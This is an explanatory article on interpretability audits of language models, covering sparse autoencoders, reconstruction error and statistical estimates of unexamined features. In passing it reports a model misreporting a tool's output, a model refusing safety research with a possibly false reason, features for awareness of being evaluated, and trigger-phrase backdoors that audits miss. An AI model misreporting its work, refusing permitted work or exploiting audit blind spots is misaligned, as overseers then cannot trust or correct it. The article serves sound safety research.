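# What an interpretability audit of some features can say about the features it did not examine

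## What does an interpretability audit examine, and what does it leave out?

An interpretability audit is an inspection of the inside of an AI model for signs of danger that might not appear in the model's answers. In ordinary testing, by contrast, people or other AI systems send a model questions and judge the replies. Auditors can read only part of what goes on in a large model, but they usually want a conclusion about all of it. Survey statisticians face this problem too, because they have to describe a whole population even though some of the people in it never answer.

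### Activations, features and superposition

A language model turns text into numbers, transforms the numbers in a series of steps called layers, and turns the result back into text. The text enters as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every layer the model holds a long list of numbers for each token, and these lists are its activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's introduction for general readers, compares activations to brain activity, in that they carry the model's thinking but are hard to decode.

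Some parts of a model consist of neurons, units that each output one number. A neuron usually doesn't track just one thing, so the simplest approach, reading neurons one at a time, mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that larger units called attention heads, which move information between tokens, also mix unrelated things, and that some representations may span several layers.

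Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that stand for something, such as a topic, a tone or an intention. They usually assume that each feature is a direction in the space of possible activations. When a text is about San Francisco, the activation moves along a particular direction, and the distance it moves is the strength of the feature. A list of 1,000 numbers has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on artificial data and showed that these networks store more features than they have dimensions, provided that each feature is rare. Storing more features than dimensions is called superposition.

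*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how two dimensions can represent three features, and of when this fails. Three arrows of length 1, drawn from one point and 120 degrees apart, represent the features. If only the first feature is present, with strength t, a reading along its own arrow gives t, and a reading along either of the others gives −t/2. Setting negative readings to zero (an operation known as ReLU, common in neural networks) removes the two false readings and leaves the correct one. But if all three features are present with equal strength, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero. An input with none of the three features also produces zero, so no method of reading the activation can tell the two inputs apart.

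### One activation through a sparse autoencoder

Researchers know the directions in a toy network, but in a trained language model they have to estimate them from the activations. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. These entries are called latents. Many papers also call them "features", but a latent may not match a feature that the model uses.

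For one activation x, the result is

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + error

Here vᵢ is the direction of latent i, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that latent is active, and b is a list of numbers that is the same for every activation. To get fᵢ(x), the SAE takes a weighted sum of the numbers in x, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. It then multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results to b. The reconstruction error is x minus this sum. Training penalizes both the squared size of the error and the total strength of the latents, and the second penalty keeps most latents at zero.

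For example, suppose x is (4, 1), b is zero, and the SAE has three latents along the three arrows above: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The SAE measures x along each arrow and subtracts 0.5.

- The measurements are 4, −1.13 and −2.87.
- After the subtraction, and with negatives set to zero, the strengths are 3.5, 0 and 0.
- The reconstruction is therefore (3.5, 0), and the error is (0.5, 1).

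An auditor who reads only the latents sees latent 1 at strength 3.5 and nothing else. The missing 0.5 comes from the pressure towards small strengths, a known fault that *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) discusses as shrinkage. The missing 1 is more troubling because it could be either noise or a feature that the dictionary has no entry for.

Real dictionaries are much larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents in each SAE were active on a given token.

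The latents come without names, so researchers label each one by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and having a person or another language model write a phrase for what those texts have in common. For one latent in the largest dictionary, the strongest examples were nearly all mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones included similar bridges and other tourist sights. Templeton and colleagues then set this latent to ten times its usual maximum, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. This added evidence about the latent's effect on the output, which a label based on texts alone lacks.

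Labels can be incomplete or too broad. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) includes a latent that seems at first to be about musicians, but many of the texts that activate it also refer to danger, harm or other sensitive subjects. An auditor searching the labels for "harm" could have missed it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs, and found many features that seemed to make a model produce one particular word. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. The same problem matters for safety work because a latent labeled "deception" may fire only on deceptive passages and still miss most of them. Templeton and colleagues could check whether a feature fired only on what its label described, but had more trouble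 measuring how much it missed.

### From the whole model to the audited set

An interpretability audit leaves out much of the model before the auditor judges anything, in part because its tools don't read every location. An SAE usually covers one layer. Templeton and colleagues argue that this is less limiting than it sounds, since they read the residual stream, a running total to which every earlier layer has added its output. But the SAE still misses features that later layers complete. These methods also don't explain attention, which determines which earlier tokens the model draws on. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off at "Aunt". Their method correctly traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it can't show why the model attended to that token.

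An audit also leaves out the reconstruction error, which accounted for up to about a third of the variation in the activations in Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries. This error can be larger on some texts than on others. In one test by Ameisen and colleagues, a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled capital letters and the model refused. Almost everything the method recorded on the scrambled words was error, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. They thought this happened because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. People who attack models write unusual prompts on purpose, so large errors on such prompts are a serious gap in an audit.

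Then there are latents that nobody can label. Of the 34 million in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, about 65% never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves no texts to label them from. Others respond to a jumble. Sheshadri's group, whose benchmark of deliberately compromised models tests auditing tools, had to decide what to do with jumbles. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, gave an AI investigator an SAE tool that worked as follows:

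- it ran 50 general-purpose prompts through a version of the model Llama 3.3 70B and recorded the activations at layer 50;
- at each token it kept the 50 most active latents;
- a language model scored whether those latents shared a theme, and the tool threw away the tokens that scored too low.

Their reason for the last step was that incoherent tokens probably reflect noise, which is probably mostly true. But removing that noise also removes any feature whose latents the scorer rates as incoherent, and the audit also leaves out any feature that none of the 50 prompts activates.

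Finally, an audit leaves out many well-labelled latents because there are too many to read. With up to 300 active latents per token, a transcript of 1,000 tokens gives up to 300,000 activations. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives a range of thousands to millions for even short transcripts, and describes many of the latents as "boring" because they concern syntax or the choice of a particular word. Auditors therefore read the latents that are most active, have changed most, or have alarming labels. They rarely examine inactive latents, although inactivity can matter. Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that familiar names switch off, and to explain why a model makes something up, a researcher may need to know why those features were *not* active.

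From here on, examined features are those that the audit found, interpreted and judged. All other features are unexamined, including any that it found but did not interpret, or interpreted but did not judge.

### Four kinds of claim

How much an audit's omissions matter depends on what the auditor wants to conclude. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report that accompanied the model's release, includes many of the kinds of conclusions auditors want to draw.

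A prevalence claim is about the share of features that are harmful. Missing one feature among thousands barely changes that percentage, but it matters what the percentage counts. Anthropic reported that one class of features for the awareness of being tested became active, for genuine reasons, on roughly 1 in 1,000 training transcripts. This is a share of transcripts, so it can't be used to infer a share of features.

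An absence claim is a claim that the model contains no feature of a given kind, and a single counterexample refutes it. The system card makes a narrower claim of this sort. Claude Opus 4.6 had refused to help with a piece of safety research, saying the work would undermine safety evaluations, and Anthropic's staff wondered whether this odd reason was a cover story. At the relevant points they found "no concerning feature activations related to concealment, deception, or false excuses", apart from some that the user's request had already set off. This is reasonable evidence about a few passages in one transcript, but a claim about the whole model would need much more.

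Even a direct search for a named feature can mislead. Shi and colleagues consider two features that share one number, which the first pushes up and the second pushes down. Each is present independently with probability p. The best linear reading of that number recovers half of the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. Treating positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second recovers all but p/(1−p) of the variance, or about 99% when p is 1%. An auditor using a linear probe (a simple detector for one named property) would therefore get a mediocre score for a rare feature that the model stores almost perfectly.

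A third kind of claim is that certain features account for a behaviour. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the tool had returned 491. A first look found features for bugs and deception. Anthropic then traced which features influenced which, and found that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question and was drawing on that result. The company concluded that the substitution was not intentional deception, although features for deception became active *after* the model had written the wrong report. An explanation like this can be right about every feature it includes and still be incomplete, because something in the reconstruction error or the attention patterns may also have contributed.

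The last kind of audit compares models, or stages in the training of one model. Anthropic's staff inspected by hand the SAE features whose activity had risen or fallen most between training checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6, and saw no especially concerning pattern. The same analysis of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown a dramatic rise in features for the awareness of being evaluated. If the dictionary misses the same things on both sides of a comparison, some of the effect cancels out, but comparison is less reliable for detecting something new. If training creates a feature for which the dictionary has no entry, the change may show up only as a larger reconstruction error, and a ranking of latents by change will not include that feature.

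### The hope of a complete list

If auditors could list every feature, the absence claim would be the easiest of the four to check. Elhage and colleagues gave the prospect of such a list as a main reason for studying superposition. They argued that it would let researchers make statements about *all* the basic units of a network's computation, and so move towards showing that certain mechanisms do not exist. It might also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

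"Toy Models of Superposition" suggests that "there is no deception feature" is the wrong claim to aim for, because a model that has to represent the world will represent deception, just as anyone who understands a story about a liar must. It suggests trying to show instead that none of the deception features takes part in certain specified circuits (groups of features that work together). This still requires a complete list of the model's features and an understanding of what each one does.

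Without superposition, one could go through the neurons one by one. To deal with superposition, the paper proposed three routes: train models that don't have it, find the directions after training, or combine the two. Bricken and colleagues tried the first and gave up on it. A toy case shows part of their reasoning. One neuron is either on or off, and there are four equally likely inputs, A to D, each followed by its own next token. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82, if the neuron responds to A alone, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if it responds to both A and B. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two inputs, even though nothing is in superposition.

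Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and found many latents that people could interpret. Seven months later, Templeton and colleagues trained much larger SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. They did not believe they had found anywhere near all the features, even in the one layer they studied. They thought it quite likely that they were short by orders of magnitude, and they had no estimate of the total. Finding all the features in every layer would take much more computation than training the model had.

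So an audit works from a partial list, and a conclusion about the features that are not on it has to come from inference.

### The audit as a survey

Survey statisticians have notation for this situation, and it carries over with little change.

| | Household survey | Interpretability audit |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Every household in a city | Every feature in the model |
| Response indicator R | 1 if the household answers, otherwise 0 | 1 if the feature is examined, otherwise 0 |
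| Outcome Y | 1 if someone there is out of work, otherwise 0 | 1 if the feature is harmful, otherwise 0 |
| Quantity to estimate | Share of households with Y = 1 | Share of features with Y = 1 |

The difficulty in both columns is that Y has a value for every member of the population, but the investigator sees it only where R = 1. A prevalence claim is about the average of Y, and a comparison is about the difference between two such averages. An absence claim is that Y is zero everywhere, for whichever kind of harm Y records. The claim that some features account for a behaviour fits this scheme less neatly, because each feature is weighted by how much it contributes to the behaviour.

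The parallel with a survey is imperfect in other ways. A latent that nobody examined is like a household that received the questionnaire and did not return it. A feature with no latent is more like a household missing from the address list, which the surveyor may not know exists. Both have R = 0, but auditors can only go back and examine the first. Auditors can also misjudge the features they do examine, just as people can give wrong answers. In what follows, a harmful feature is one that helps to produce behaviour the auditors want to rule out. A feature that merely represents deception should not count, because, as Templeton and colleagues warn, knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

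An invented audit will serve as the running example. A model has 100,000 features. The auditors examine 20,000 of them and judge 40 to be harmful, which is 0.2% of the examined features. The other 80,000 are unexamined. Write q for the unknown share of harmful features among those 80,000, and suppose for now that the auditors judged correctly. The share in the whole model is then

0.2 × 0.002 + 0.8 × q = 0.0004 + 0.8q

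The audit supplies every number in this formula except q. If we assume q is also 0.2%, there are 160 harmful features in the unexamined part and 200 in the whole model. Whether that assumption is justified depends on why those features went unexamined. The reasons may be unrelated to harm, unrelated to harm among features with the same recorded traits, or related to harm even among features with the same recorded traits.

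These numbers come from an invented audit, and they rest on the large assumption that features can be counted. Elhage and colleagues found it hard even to give a satisfactory definition of a feature, and the count changes with the dictionary. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single "San Francisco" latent in the smallest SAE became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. If that latent had represented something harmful, auditors would have counted one, two or eleven harmful features in the same model, depending on which SAE they used. The invented audit avoids this problem by fixing the list of 100,000 features in advance.

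## How much of a model goes unexamined?

We can calculate that the invented audit leaves 80% of the features unexamined because the example fixes the total at 100,000. Nobody knows the total for a real language model, so researchers measure the gap in other ways. They calculate how much of the variation in the activations an SAE fails to reproduce, how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activations, or how many prompts they can explain. They can also try to estimate the number of missing features from partial lists, as ecologists do with fish and butterflies. The answers can differ widely. For one SAE described below, the unexplained part is 0.04% or 33%, depending on whether the calculation includes one particular direction.

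### Unexplained variance

To turn the reconstruction error into a single figure, researchers usually calculate the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = average of |x − x̂|² ÷ average of |x − x̄|²

Here x is an activation, x̂ is its reconstruction, x̄ is the average activation, and |…|² is the sum of the squared entries. An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than always guessing the average activation. The activation (4, 1) in the earlier example had an error of (0.5, 1), so its squared error is 1.25. If the average activation is zero, the denominator is 16 + 1 = 17, and the FVU for this one activation is about 7%. In practice, researchers average the numerator and denominator over many thousands of tokens before dividing.

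An FVU of 7% means that the dictionary reproduces 93% of the variance in the model's activations, including the part reproduced by latents that nobody has examined. Variance is also a poor guide to the number of features, since an unexplained 1% might contain a handful of features or a huge number. A feature that is active with strength s on a small share p of tokens adds about ps² to the variance. Ten thousand features that are each active on one token in a million therefore add about as much as one equally strong feature that is active on one token in a hundred.

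In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined what the unexplained part consists of. They ran published SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models on about 247,000 activations. For each SAE, they found the linear map that best predicts the reconstruction error from the activation. They called the predictable part linear error and the remainder nonlinear error. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE. This result is more likely if the error contains missing features than if it is random noise, because a linear map can pick a feature's direction out of an activation.

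They then compared SAEs of different sizes, all with about 60 active latents per token. In the middle layers, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, so the whole improvement came from linear error. The total also seemed to be levelling off somewhat above the nonlinear part. This suggests three components:

- absent features, the part of the error that disappears as the dictionary grows;
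- linear error that remains however large the dictionary becomes;
- nonlinear error, which also remains.

Suppose an SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, this share levels off at 20% as SAEs of the same kind get larger, and nonlinear error is 12% of the variance. Absent features then account for 10 percentage points, linear error that persists at any size for 8, and nonlinear error for 12. A much larger SAE of the same kind would remove only the 10 points due to absent features.

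This split depends on extending curves beyond the largest SAEs the researchers had, and in some layers outside the middle, nonlinear error did fall a little as the SAEs grew. Some separate evidence suggests that the two kinds of error differ. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each kind, using a case where the two errors were about equal in size. The SAE for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for linear error, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are fairly small, so I would not rule out ordinary features in the nonlinear part.

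Larger SAEs mostly have trouble with the same passages as smaller ones. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues predicted a larger SAE's squared error at each token by multiplying a smaller SAE's error by a single constant. The predictions were good, though they became less accurate as the difference in size grew. An auditor who gets a poor reconstruction of a suspicious transcript therefore can't count on a larger SAE to fix it, and shouldn't treat the larger SAE as an independent check on the model.

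Sometimes the FVU also greatly understates how much is missed. Many language models have massive activations, extremely large values in a few entries of the activation at a few tokens. These values often hardly depend on the input, and they help make certain tokens attract attention from the rest of the text. Because they are so large, most of the variance in a middle layer can lie along a single direction, the first principal component. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this direction accounted for between about 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the models they studied.

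Call that share w₁, and split each error into a part along the dominant direction and a part at right angles to it. By Pythagoras's theorem the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole, so

FVU = w₁ × FVU(dominant direction) + (1 − w₁) × FVU(everything else)

The SAEs reproduced the dominant direction almost perfectly, and errors along it made up less than 0.3% of the total error. Setting the first term to zero gives

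FVU(everything else) ≈ FVU ÷ (1 − w₁)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, one direction holds 99.888% of the variance (w₁), which leaves a fraction of 0.00112 outside it. The SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance, for a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.00037. But dividing 0.00037 by 0.00112 gives 0.33, so they fail to explain about 33% of the variance outside that direction. This approximation came within 0.2% of the measured ratio in all nine models where Delisle and Tan checked it.

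The correction matters much less for some published dictionaries. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2, the corrected figure was typically 2% to 5% higher than the ordinary one, partly because some developers rescale the activations before training. In Qwen Scope it was about 99 times higher, but it fell to nearly the same level once Delisle and Tan left out the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme values. An auditor can tell which case applies by calculating w₁, which requires no training.

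### Worse predictions

A reconstruction error matters more if the model relies on what is missing. To test this, researchers run the model on ordinary text, replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, and run the later layers on those. They measure cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. The increase in cross-entropy caused by the replacement is the replacement loss.

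In Qwen-2.5-7B, cross-entropy rose from 2.510 to 2.625, a replacement loss of 0.115. The geometric mean of the probability the model gave the correct token therefore fell by about 11%, since e^(−0.115) is about 0.89. The table compares this measure with the two versions of FVU for five of the models that Delisle and Tan tested.

| Model | Variance unexplained overall | Variance unexplained outside the dominant direction | Replacement loss |
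|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04% | 33% | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 | 0.44% | 14% | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83% | 26% | 0.089 |
| Pythia-70M | 2.0% | 11% | 0.176 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.7% | 22% | 0.080 |

The three columns rank the models quite differently, so one measure can't be substituted for another. Gemma-2-9B has the worst overall FVU but the smallest replacement loss, while Pythia-70M has the best corrected FVU but the largest replacement loss. All these SAEs were fairly small, with four times as many latents as the activation has entries, so the values would probably be lower for the largest dictionaries.

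Researchers often convert replacement loss into a percentage of loss recovered, which depends on the choice of baseline. If deleting Qwen's activations altogether raised cross-entropy to 10, the SAE would have recovered 1 − 0.115/7.49, or 98.5%, of the loss. With a gentler form of deletion that raised cross-entropy only to 4, the same SAE would have recovered 92%. (Both baselines are invented.) The raw increase is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on this choice.

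Replacement loss shows that the unexplained part of the model's activations affects its output. Engels and colleagues found that putting either the linear or the nonlinear error back into the reconstruction reduced the damage roughly in proportion to that error's size. So even the nonlinear part, which a larger SAE may never explain, affects what the model writes, though its effect is limited.

The main weakness of replacement loss for a safety audit is that it averages over ordinary text. Suppose the SAE misses a feature that matters on one token in a million, and that losing it raises −ln p by 5 on that token. The average rises by 0.000005, too little to notice among the figures in the table. A small replacement loss is therefore good evidence that the dictionary captures most of what the model needs to predict ordinary text, but weak evidence about behaviour that is rare in the test text.

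The figures above also come from replacing a single layer, and errors build up when researchers replace many. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the feedforward parts, which process each token separately, of an 18-layer model with transcoders that had 10 million features in total, and kept the original attention layers. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. They had left out prompts where the original model's prediction was wrong or had a probability of at least 80%, so agreement on ordinary text could well be higher.

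### Prompts without an explanation

Auditors often want to know why a model gave a particular answer, and they can count how often their tools provide an explanation. *Circuit Tracing* uses attribution graphs, which show the features active on one prompt, with arrows showing how strongly each feature influences the others and the answer. The graphs also contain error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce.

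*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied these graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", as expected from the graph.

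Lindsey and colleagues reported that their tool gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they said this was difficult to quantify precisely. The figure is their rough judgment about prompts they chose, so it isn't an estimate for any defined population of prompts. They also described their published examples as success cases and a biased sample, and thought that even these captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

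Researchers lose part of each explanation when they make the graph readable. The graph for a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues kept only the most influential parts. Their usual settings removed about 90% of the nodes and lost about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained.

It can also be unclear whether anything is missing. Lindsey and colleagues studied rhyming poems written by Claude 3.5 Haiku. In about half of them, they found features for a possible rhyme before the model had begun the line that would end with it. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or it may have planned with features that the transcoders did not contain, and an investigator can't tell which.

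There are more recent figures for how complete attribution graphs are, though they measure something else. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a paper on software for training transcoders, reports results for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The transcoders explained about 70% to 80% of the variance, with a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the answer that passes through features instead of error nodes. The completeness score is the share of direct influence on each node that comes from something other than an error node.

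It makes sense for completeness to be higher, because small gaps compound along a chain. If 5% of the influence at each step comes from error nodes, the share that avoids them over four steps is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Depending on the measure, the same transcoders miss 20% to 30%, 20% or 5%.

All of these scores can be computed without understanding the features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses stricter versions, which count only the influence that passes through features already grouped by concept. These are closer to what an auditor needs, since an unlabelled feature in a graph is still unexamined. Even with these versions, a score of 0.8 would be consistent with the estimate of a quarter, because a graph can account for most of the influence and still make little sense to its reader.

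### Counting features by capture-recapture

Estimating how common something is among a model's features requires the total number of features, which none of the measures so far provides. If auditors examine 20,000 features, they have covered 20% of the model if it has 100,000 features, but less than 5% if it has 437,000. Ecologists have a standard method for estimating totals they can't count directly.

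To estimate the number of fish in a lake, an ecologist catches n₁ fish, marks them and puts them back. Later the ecologist catches n₂ fish and finds that m of them have marks. If the second catch is a fair sample, the marked share of the catch should be about the same as the marked share of the lake, so m/n₂ ≈ n₁/N. Rearranging gives

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

For features, two SAEs can serve as the two catches. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the seed, which sets the random numbers that training starts from. They paired the latents of the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted two paired latents as shared if the directions used to detect them (encoder) had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the directions used to write them (decoder) did too. A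 cosine similarity of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Each SAE for one part of Llama 3 8B had about 131,000 latents, and the two SAEs shared only 30% of them. Paulo and Belrose did not estimate a total, but the formula can be applied to their numbers. With n₁ = n₂ = 131,072 and m = 39,322, N is about 437,000. Together, the two SAEs contain about 223,000 different latents, which would leave about 214,000 features in neither. A single SAE would have found 30% of the features in this part of the model.

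Another experiment by Paulo and Belrose shows that some features are easier to catch than others, contrary to the calculation's assumption. They trained nine SAEs on a smaller model, Pythia-160M, and any two of them shared about 42% of their latents. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of turning up in each other SAE, about 1% (0.58⁸) would turn up in none of the other eight. The actual share was about 35%, because some latents turn up in nearly every SAE and others in almost none.

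Unequal chances make the estimate too low. Suppose feature i has probability pᵢ of turning up in any given SAE, independently of the other SAEs. Each SAE then contains about Σpᵢ features and any two share about Σpᵢ², so the formula gives

estimate ≈ (Σpᵢ)² ÷ Σpᵢ² = N ÷ (1 + c²)

where c is the standard deviation of the probabilities divided by their mean. Imagine a layer with 10,000 features that have a 90% chance of being caught and 100,000 that have a 5% chance. Each SAE catches about 14,000 features, and two SAEs share about 8,350. The formula gives about 23,500, when the true total is 110,000. The second catch looks familiar because both SAEs keep finding the same easy features.

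Researchers can measure some of this inequality. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes a way to estimate each latent's chance of reappearing by training several more SAEs and counting how many contain a match. A single SAE may be enough to predict the result. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), ranking latents by six statistics from one training run placed a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% when ranking them by how often they were active. Such estimates could improve the formula, but they start from latents that at least one SAE has found, so they provide little information about features whose chance of being found is close to zero.

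Other errors make the estimate too high. If two SAEs represent the same thing in slightly different ways, the pair may fall below the 0.7 threshold and not be counted as a match. If the true overlap in Llama 3 8B were 60% instead of 30%, the estimate would drop from 437,000 to 218,000. There is some evidence of this problem. Delisle and Tan summarize *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* as finding that single features often fail to recur, but the wider spaces they span largely do. Two SAEs may therefore represent much of the same information but divide it into different features.

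How often latents recur also depends on how researchers train the SAE. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, about 64% of latents were stable when the SAE could use 64 latents per token, 56% when it could use 128, and almost none when it could use 256. Delisle and Tan found an overlap of about 47% for GPT-2 with SAEs that limit the number of active latents (known as TopK), and 78% with SAEs that penalize the total strength of the latents. For dictionaries of 3,072 latents, the formula gives totals of about 6,600 and 3,900 features from these overlaps. Both totals are for the same model, so at least one must be wrong.

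Some researchers think the instability can be fixed. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that consistent features should be a priority and report a consistency score of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on a language model. This score is the average similarity of the paired latents, not the fraction that were shared, so it can't be used in the capture-recapture formula. On artificial data they built from 16 known features, TopK SAEs of the right size scored about 0.97 against the true list. This shows that the method can work when a true list exists and researchers know its length, but for a language model they don't know whether such a list exists or how long it would be.

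#### Is there anything to count?

Paulo and Belrose suspect that a model has no definitive list of features. They regard the latents as one useful way of dividing the space of activations. If they are right, the total number of features, N, has no true value to estimate. Their view is consistent with a result from Claude 3 Sonnet, where a single "San Francisco" latent became eleven in a larger dictionary.

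Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the opposite view in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They prove that if activations are sums of a few features from a fixed list, and certain other conditions hold, then larger SAEs should recover more of that list, starting with the most common features. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for uses such as search. About 70% of the latents in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. Some broad latents disappeared in medium-sized SAEs, apparently by splitting, but came back in larger ones, which is hard to explain if splitting continues forever.

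These results make a definite total more plausible, at least for embedding models, but they don't fix the formula. If SAEs find the most common features first, two SAEs of the same size will tend to find the same ones. If they overlap completely, m equals n₁ and the estimate of N is the size of one dictionary, even if millions of rarer features remain unfound. Peng and colleagues treat the total as unknown and probably very large.

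#### The most important latents can be the least reproducible

SAEs trained with different seeds can differ in their most important latents as well as their minor ones. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much cross-entropy rises when each is set to zero, then looked for the top 50 in SAEs trained with other seeds. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

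The dominant direction is again the reason. Suppose the SAE has to reproduce the activation (12, 0). It could do this perfectly using one latent with direction (1, 0) at strength 12. It could also use two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each at strength 10, because their second entries cancel. In a space with more dimensions there are endless such pairs, and different seeds lead to different ones. If a researcher removes the first latent of the pair, (6, −8) remains, with a large value in an entry that should be zero. This damage makes the latent look very important, although it is only half of an arbitrary pair.

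A penalty on total strength discourages this, since the penalty is 12 for the single latent and 20 for the pair. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction error. With an existing dictionary, they could reach 78% just by excluding latents that point partly along the dominant direction from the ranking. The problem was absent in the two Gemma models, where the dominant direction is weaker. The result means that an auditor who has read the top 50 latents in one SAE may have spent most of the effort on accidents of training, but it doesn't show that a model's important features are unknowable.

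### Estimating what more text would reveal

Another approach is to keep one dictionary and ask how many new latents would become active if the auditors ran more text. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, study a simple answer, written for any setting in which each observation can display several features at once. If K₁ is the number of features seen in exactly one of n samples, then

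expected number of new features in the next sample ≈ K₁ ÷ n

This works because the features that one sample adds to the rest are exactly those that appear in no other sample. The average number of such features over all n samples is K₁/n.

Suppose auditors take one token from each of a million documents, and 50,000 latents are active on exactly one of these tokens. The next token should activate 0.05 new latents on average. Ayed and colleagues also bound the error of this estimate. If about 300 latents are active per token, the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.025. Their proof assumes that features appear independently of each other, which is doubtful for a language model because a text about a bridge activates many related latents together.

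The estimate is a rate of discovery, and very different numbers of unseen latents can produce the same rate. It could come from 50,000 unseen latents each active on one token in a million, or from 5 million each active on one in 100 million. The number of latents seen exactly twice would help distinguish these cases, since it would be about 25,000 in the first and 250 in the second. But ten million latents each active on one token in a trillion would add only about ten sightings to the whole sample, and no formula could detect them reliably. The calculation also excludes features that have no latent in the dictionary.

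Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, distinguishes between how much there is to discover and how much a further search will discover. The second is easier to estimate, provided the search isn't too long. For a second sample as large as the first, a classic estimate of the number of new species is K₁ − K₂ + K₃ − …, where K₁ is the number of species seen once in the first sample, K₂ is the number seen twice, and so on. Predicting much further ahead requires an assumption about how quickly rare species thin out. Without one, the further search can exceed the first sample only by a factor proportional to the logarithm of that sample's size. For a million tokens the natural logarithm is about 14, so, ignoring constants, the auditors could hope to predict what 14 million more tokens would reveal, which is far less text than a widely used model handles.

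Even a short-range prediction can fail when discoveries come in clusters. Eriksson imagines that all the animals live in one cave, so an expedition finds either every species or none. Until someone finds the cave, no one can estimate from the data how many species are inside. A behaviour that depends on a secret trigger phrase could pose the same problem, because all its features might stay inactive, and so add nothing to K₁, until someone types the phrase.

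## What decides which features get examined?

An audit can miss a feature at any stage, from the choice of layer to the choice of which latents to open. If it misses harmful and harmless features equally often, the examined features still contain the right share of harmful ones. Otherwise, as long as harmful features are uncommon,

share in the whole model ≈ share among examined features × b ÷ a

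Here a is the probability that the audit examines a given harmful feature, and b is the same probability for a harmless one. In the invented audit, 0.2% of the examined features were harmful. If a equals b, the share in the whole model is also about 0.2%, or 200 features. If a is a fifth of b, the share is about 1%, or nearly 1,000 features. If a is twice b, it is about 0.1%, or 100 features.

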